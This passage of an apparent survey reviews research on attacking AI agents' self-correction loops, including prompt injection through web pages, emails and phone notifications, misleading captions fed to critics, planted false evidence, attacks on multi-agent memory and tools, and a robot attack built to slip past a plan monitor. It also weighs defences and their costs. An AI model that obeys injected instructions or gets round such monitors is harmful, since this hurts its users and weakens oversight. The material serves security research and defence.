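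Both attacks were also designed before Hydra existed, on surrogate models that are not part of it, so they did not account for DETR's priority in the decision rule or the questions the agent asks after a disagreement. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, could target the detector first. The researchers list confident agreement on a wrong answer among ORCA's limitations. Such agreement would stop the loop after its first round.

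## 2024 to 2026: attacks aimed at the loop itself

The attacks on Hydra and ORCA were built for other models and changed only the photograph. A self-correction loop also takes in tool results, critiques and notes from earlier rounds. An attacker who can alter any of these may lower the loop's correction rate by stopping it from fixing errors, or raise its corruption rate by leading it to replace right answers with wrong ones.

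### Where an attacker can get in

There are four main points of attack.

- An altered input, such as a photograph, can cause a wrong first answer and then mislead every later check of the same photograph.
- To change an observation, the attacker needs no access to the system, only to something that a tool will read, such as a web page, an email or a product listing.
- A misled critic can approve a bad answer, which ends the loop, or reject a good one and propose a harmful revision.
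- A false note in the memory carried into later rounds can keep affecting the model after the page it came from has gone.

A single web page can affect three parts of the loop in turn. The search tool returns the page, the critic relies on it, and the critique then goes into memory.

### Why the attack should be adaptive

Once a defence is known, an attacker can look for a way round it. Let S(a, d) be the success rate of attack a against defence d. A test with one fixed attack a₀ measures S(a₀, d), but users are exposed to the best attack that anyone can find once d is in place:

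maxₐ S(a, d) ≥ S(a₀, d)

Testing a defence against a fixed attack can show that it fails, but not that it works. Testing it against an adaptive attack gives a better estimate of how well the strongest possible attack would do, though the estimate is still too low if the testers missed a stronger one.

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested attacks on a simulated robot whose model writes a plan before it moves. A monitor compared the plan with the user's instruction. When an attack replaced the object named in the plan, the monitor flagged 98.9% of runs. When another attack kept the plan looking consistent with the instruction, the monitor flagged only 5.5%, slightly less than its false-alarm rate of 6.3% on normal runs. Both attacks lowered the robot's success rate by about eight percentage points.

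### A controlled test of an attacked critic

In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested attacks that reach the critic as well as the model it is checking. They wrote 200 attack tasks for VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shopping site, a classifieds site and a forum. The attacker was an ordinary user, such as a seller, who could change only their own content. In the main experiments, the attacker could alter one image by at most ε = 16/256, and the image took up less than 5% of the page. The attacker tried either to mislead the agent about a detail of an item, such as its price, or to make it take an action, such as adding the item to the cart.

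The agent used GPT-4o, which received a screenshot of the page and captions from an open captioning model. The attacker knew the captioner's weights and altered the image to produce a misleading caption. This succeeded for 92% of captions, but GPT-4o pursued the attacker's goal in only 31% of tasks.

Wu and colleagues then added a Reflexion-style evaluator, which either accepted each attempt or wrote a reflection for one more try. They also tested a tree-search agent, in which the main model proposes several actions and a value function scores them. They gave each component either the true caption or the misleading one so that they could separate the components' effects. The table shows how often the attacker achieved their goal.

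| Components that received the misleading caption | Agent with evaluator (%) | Agent with tree search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, with no critic in the agent | 31 | 31 |
| Main model only | 25 | 26 |
| Main model and critic | 36 | 38 |
| Critic only | 8 | 8 |

An evaluator with the true caption helped only a little. The first attempt served the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks, and the evaluator accepted it in 18% of all tasks. Second attempts added 7 percentage points, for a total of 25%.

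With the misleading caption, the evaluator helped the attacker in two ways. It approved more harmful attempts, in 21% of tasks. It also rejected more harmless attempts, and in 6% of tasks it wrote a reflection that directed the agent towards the attacker's goal, compared with none when it had the true caption. Second attempts must have added about 15 percentage points to reach the total of 36%, roughly twice as much as before. The harmful reflections can explain most of that increase. Some of it may have come from the extra attempts themselves, in which the main model received the misleading caption again.

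When the attack targeted only the evaluator, the main model had the true caption on both attempts, so the attack could reach it only through the evaluator's reflections. Harmful reflections appeared in 9% of tasks, and the agent reached the attacker's goal in 8%. It apparently acted on nearly all of these reflections, but on only about a third of the misleading captions. The sample is small (about 18 reflections if the rate covers all 200 tasks), and those tasks may have been easier to attack. Still, a loop works only if the reviser acts on the critique, and an attacker can exploit that.

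In the tree-search agent, a misled value function gave high scores to harmful actions. A main model given the true caption rarely assigned such actions a high probability, but the search also samples less likely actions, so the candidates the value function scored sometimes included a harmful one.

With 200 tasks, the increase from 31% to 36% is only ten tasks, and the increase to 38% is 14. Neither is strong evidence alone, but both designs followed the same pattern. The setting also favoured the attacker, because the captioner's weights were public and every task began on the page with the altered item. An attack built on other models succeeded in 19% of tasks when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and in 10% without captions.

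### Prompt injection through observations

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. This can work because an observation enters the same context as the user's request, and the model has to determine which text to follow. Wu and colleagues found that one piece of text in a listing redirected GPT-4o in 40% of tasks, although every task required looking at the screenshot.

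Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions for an agent to forward private messages. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox and the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing which ones use an agent.

InjecAgent (2024) was an early benchmark of such attacks on ReAct-style agents with tools. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used phone notifications to attack agents that operate Android apps. They attacked the stopping rule by trying to convince the agent that its task was already finished. They also sent notifications during the roughly 3 to 12 seconds the model spent reasoning, so that the agent acted on a screen that had since changed. Combining the two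 methods gave attack success rates of up to 93% on 61 easy tasks. However, one agent based on GLM-4V-Plus was misled in 81% of tasks while its task success rate fell by only one point, so being misled did not always make an agent fail.

By 2026, developers were publishing attack success rates for their models. These rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, so the table separates single attempts from repeated ones. Most rows use a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which collects attacks from public competitions.

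| Model | Test | One attempt (%) | Repeated attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Controlling a screen | 17.8 | 78.6 (200 attempts) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 0.4 | 4.8 (15 attempts) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 0.6 | 6.5 (15 attempts) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | 0.1 | 1.0 (15 attempts) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | – | 27.0 (15 attempts) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | – | 8.5 (15 attempts) |

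The first row comes from VentureBeat, which reports that safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. The much slower rise suggests that some scenarios were easy to attack and others resisted nearly every attempt.

The Claude figures on the Gray Swan benchmark come from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, and the last two rows from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The two companies used slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks and different safeguards, so small gaps between their models mean little. The choice of attacks also affects the measured rate. The Decoder had earlier reported 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, and the later figure of 4.8% followed the addition of nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

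Gray Swan's benchmark reuses existing attacks. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios and then ran 200 times on each. Against Fable 5.1, the first version succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, and a stronger version did so in 38. The stronger version succeeded in 56.9% of attempts, compared with 0.1% for the attacks in the fixed benchmark. The test deliberately favours the attacker, who would not normally get to practise on the exact task. However, the first version was not fully adaptive, because it learned by attacking earlier Claude models and then ran unchanged against the newer ones.

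The stronger attacker often succeeded against the complete Fable 5.1 system, but only when a safety classifier blocked a request and passed it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier redirected about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

### Poisoned evidence

An attacker can also plant a false statement that contains no instruction, which a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss. Fact-checking loops are especially vulnerable to this because they are meant to change an answer when a source contradicts it. If CRITIC's search for Hertfordshire's chief fire officer had returned a planted page naming a fictitious successor, the system would have had the same kind of reason to revise its answer as it did with the genuine page. The trace would have contained a sensible query, a relevant passage and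 a conclusion that followed from it.

More searches can increase a loop's exposure to planted pages. If each search independently has a 5% chance of returning one, a loop that searches seven times has about a 30% chance of retrieving at least one. More searches also find more legitimate sources, so the result depends on whether the critic compares the sources or follows the latest one. CRITIC's search extracts were short, which gave it little basis for judging a source.

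Wu and colleagues' experiments included a related case, false beliefs about items, but their success rates combine it with other goals. Accidental errors give some idea of the danger. In Reitich's experiment, a weaker model's solutions made Llama 3.2 much less accurate, although nobody had designed them as an attack.

### Does more reasoning help?

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that letting a model reason for longer often made attacks less successful. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, without training them to resist the attacks. In one test, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. Longer attacks worked better, but for an attack of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the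 models reasoned more.

The same happened in most settings of a browsing test, where the attacker put instructions on a web page for the model to output a particular word. The page still contained the right answer to the user's question, so this test covered prompt injection but not poisoned evidence. More reasoning also helped a version of o1 classify images with adversarial perturbations.

Forty people then tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the averages for the three levels in between were almost the same (15.6 to 16.8).

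Zaremba and colleagues found three exceptions:

- More reasoning did not help when the rules were ambiguous. The attacker could find a wording for which an answer was not clearly forbidden, and longer thought could not settle what the rule meant.
- An attack could persuade the model to think less. This was more effective against o1-mini than against o1-preview.
- Unusually long reasoning could be a bad sign. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of responses than in those of median length. The model had apparently become stuck in unproductive thought.

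Results from 2026 are also mixed. Anthropic ran Shade against two models with reasoning on and off. The table shows the attack success rate per attempt, with no extra safeguards in place.

| Test | Opus 5, reasoning on (%) | Opus 5, off (%) | Sonnet 5, on (%) | Sonnet 5, off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 2.7 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 90.9 | 84.9 | 19.5 | 40.3 |
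| Controlling a screen | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

Reasoning lowered attack success in four of the six comparisons. In the other two, it made no useful difference or did slight harm. The coding results for Opus 5 are hard to interpret because the fallback model answered many requests, but Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks in the first coding test.

Repeated internal processing does not always protect a model either. Trinh and colleagues tested a robot model that refines its internal numbers up to 12 times before acting, without writing any text. Random noise in the image cut its success rate from 89.2% to 14.8%, and a deliberate perturbation cut it to zero. The success rate under attack was also zero with four or eight refinements. The researchers tested only one model of this type, so the weakness may come from another part of its design.

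These findings are consistent with the evidence that an attacked evaluator can cause harm, because the o1 experiments used the extra computation to let one model reason longer about the same material, while the web-agent experiments used it to run a separate component that received the misleading caption and then advised the main model.

### Systems of several agents

In the 2026 conference paper *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues attacked a system with a master agent, six specialists and 13 tools. The system answered questions about images using ReAct, Reflexion or Plan-and-Solve (writing a plan and then carrying it out). The researchers counted attack success only on questions the system had answered correctly before the attack, so their figure is a corruption rate. The table gives some of the results with GPT-4o.

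| What the attacker changed | ReAct (%) | Plan-and-Solve (%) | Reflexion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and question | 43.2 | 38.7 | 34.5 |
| Shared memory | 42.5 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Tools (fake ones added or substituted) | 64.2 | 46.2 | 49.2 |
| Reasoning steps | 65.0 | 48.7 | 52.2 |

Attacks on the reasoning and the tools worked best, but they require the most access. Someone who can edit an agent's thoughts or replace its tools already controls much of the system. Even the first row involves more than a subtle perturbation. In one example, the original question asked what animal a woman was riding, and the right answer was an elephant. The attack edited the picture and changed the question to ask about the colour of her horse.

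Zhou and colleagues describe Reflexion as the most robust of the three designs. That was generally true with the smaller models, and Reflexion had lower rates than ReAct in every row of the table. But with GPT-4o, Reflexion and Plan-and-Solve each did better on five of the paper's ten attacks, so the benefit of reflection is less clear with a stronger model.

Several agents made the same or compatible errors in 50% to 59% of failures, depending on where the attack entered. A consistency check offers little protection when all its branches depend on the same corrupted input, because they can all produce the same mistake.

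### Remedies and their costs

In tests by Wu and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to trust the screenshot over conflicting text and to ignore hostile instructions did not lower the attack success rate. Neither did telling it to stop when it noticed a conflict. The table compares remedies that change the system in other ways.

| Remedy | Tested by | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase untrusted text | Wu and colleagues | Attack success 31% → 27.5% | Extra model calls |
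| Caption each image again and compare | Wu and colleagues | Attack success 31% → near zero | One more call per image |
| Screen tool results for injected instructions | Anthropic | Success per attempt 56.9% → 12.8% (Fable 5.1, stronger coding attacker) | Not reported |
| Require the user's approval for some actions | OpenAI | Unwanted outcomes 18.8% → 8.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Interruptions, not measured |
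| Abstain when a monitor raises an alarm | Trinh and colleagues | Flagged 27.7% of attacked runs | About 8 points of normal task success |

Captioning the images again adds a second source of evidence. This worked because the attack had targeted only the first captioner, but it added a lot of captioning work, since 70% of the pages had more than ten images. An attacker could also target the second captioner. In a separate test, an attack built on other models corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own captions, so Wu and colleagues put the worst-case attack success for this defence at up to 38%. A second source helps most when the attacker cannot tamper with it, for example a database that outsiders cannot edit. Even then, the critic has to use the evidence well. The evaluator given the true caption lowered attack success only from 31% to 25%.

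Other remedies limit what an observation can cause the agent to do. In Anthropic's products, one check screens incoming tool results and another can block a dangerous action before the agent takes it. With both checks in place, attacks against Fable 5.1 succeeded in none of 110 browser scenarios, down from ten without them. Those attacks came from tests on an older Claude model and were not adapted to beat the two checks. In the harder coding test, which used only the check on tool results, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios.

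OpenAI's approval rule covers actions such as purchases and some messages. It cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra, whose rate of data leaks was essentially unchanged. These tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, not planted attacks, so they measure how well the rule contains mistakes in general. Limits on actions also don't stop poisoned evidence from causing a wrong answer, because a model needs no permission to write an answer.

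Abstention is the most cautious response when sources disagree, but it has drawbacks even when nobody is attacking. Trinh and colleagues combined their plan monitor with a second monitor for unusual movements, and stopped the robot whenever the combined score was too high. Under attack, this lowered the success rate from 49.8% to 42.2%. Abstaining could not have raised the rate, because they counted every abstention as a failure and gave no credit for preventing a harmful movement.

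Their figures still allow a rough estimate of when abstention would pay. If the monitor stopped 27.7% of attacked runs and 7.7 points of those would have succeeded, it also stopped 20 points that would have failed. Let v be the value of a completed task, h the harm that stopping a failed run prevents, and r the share of runs under attack. The cost is about 0.08v per run, with or without an attack, and the benefit is 0.20rh. Abstention is then worthwhile when

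h/v > 0.4/r

If one run in a hundred is under attack, the monitor is worth using only if a failed run does at least 40 times as much harm as a completed task does good. That could be true of a robot working near people, but probably not of one sorting groceries. The estimate also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the monitor. When Trinh and colleagues designed an attack to avoid unusual movements, the monitor detected fewer attacks and the robot completed fewer tasks.
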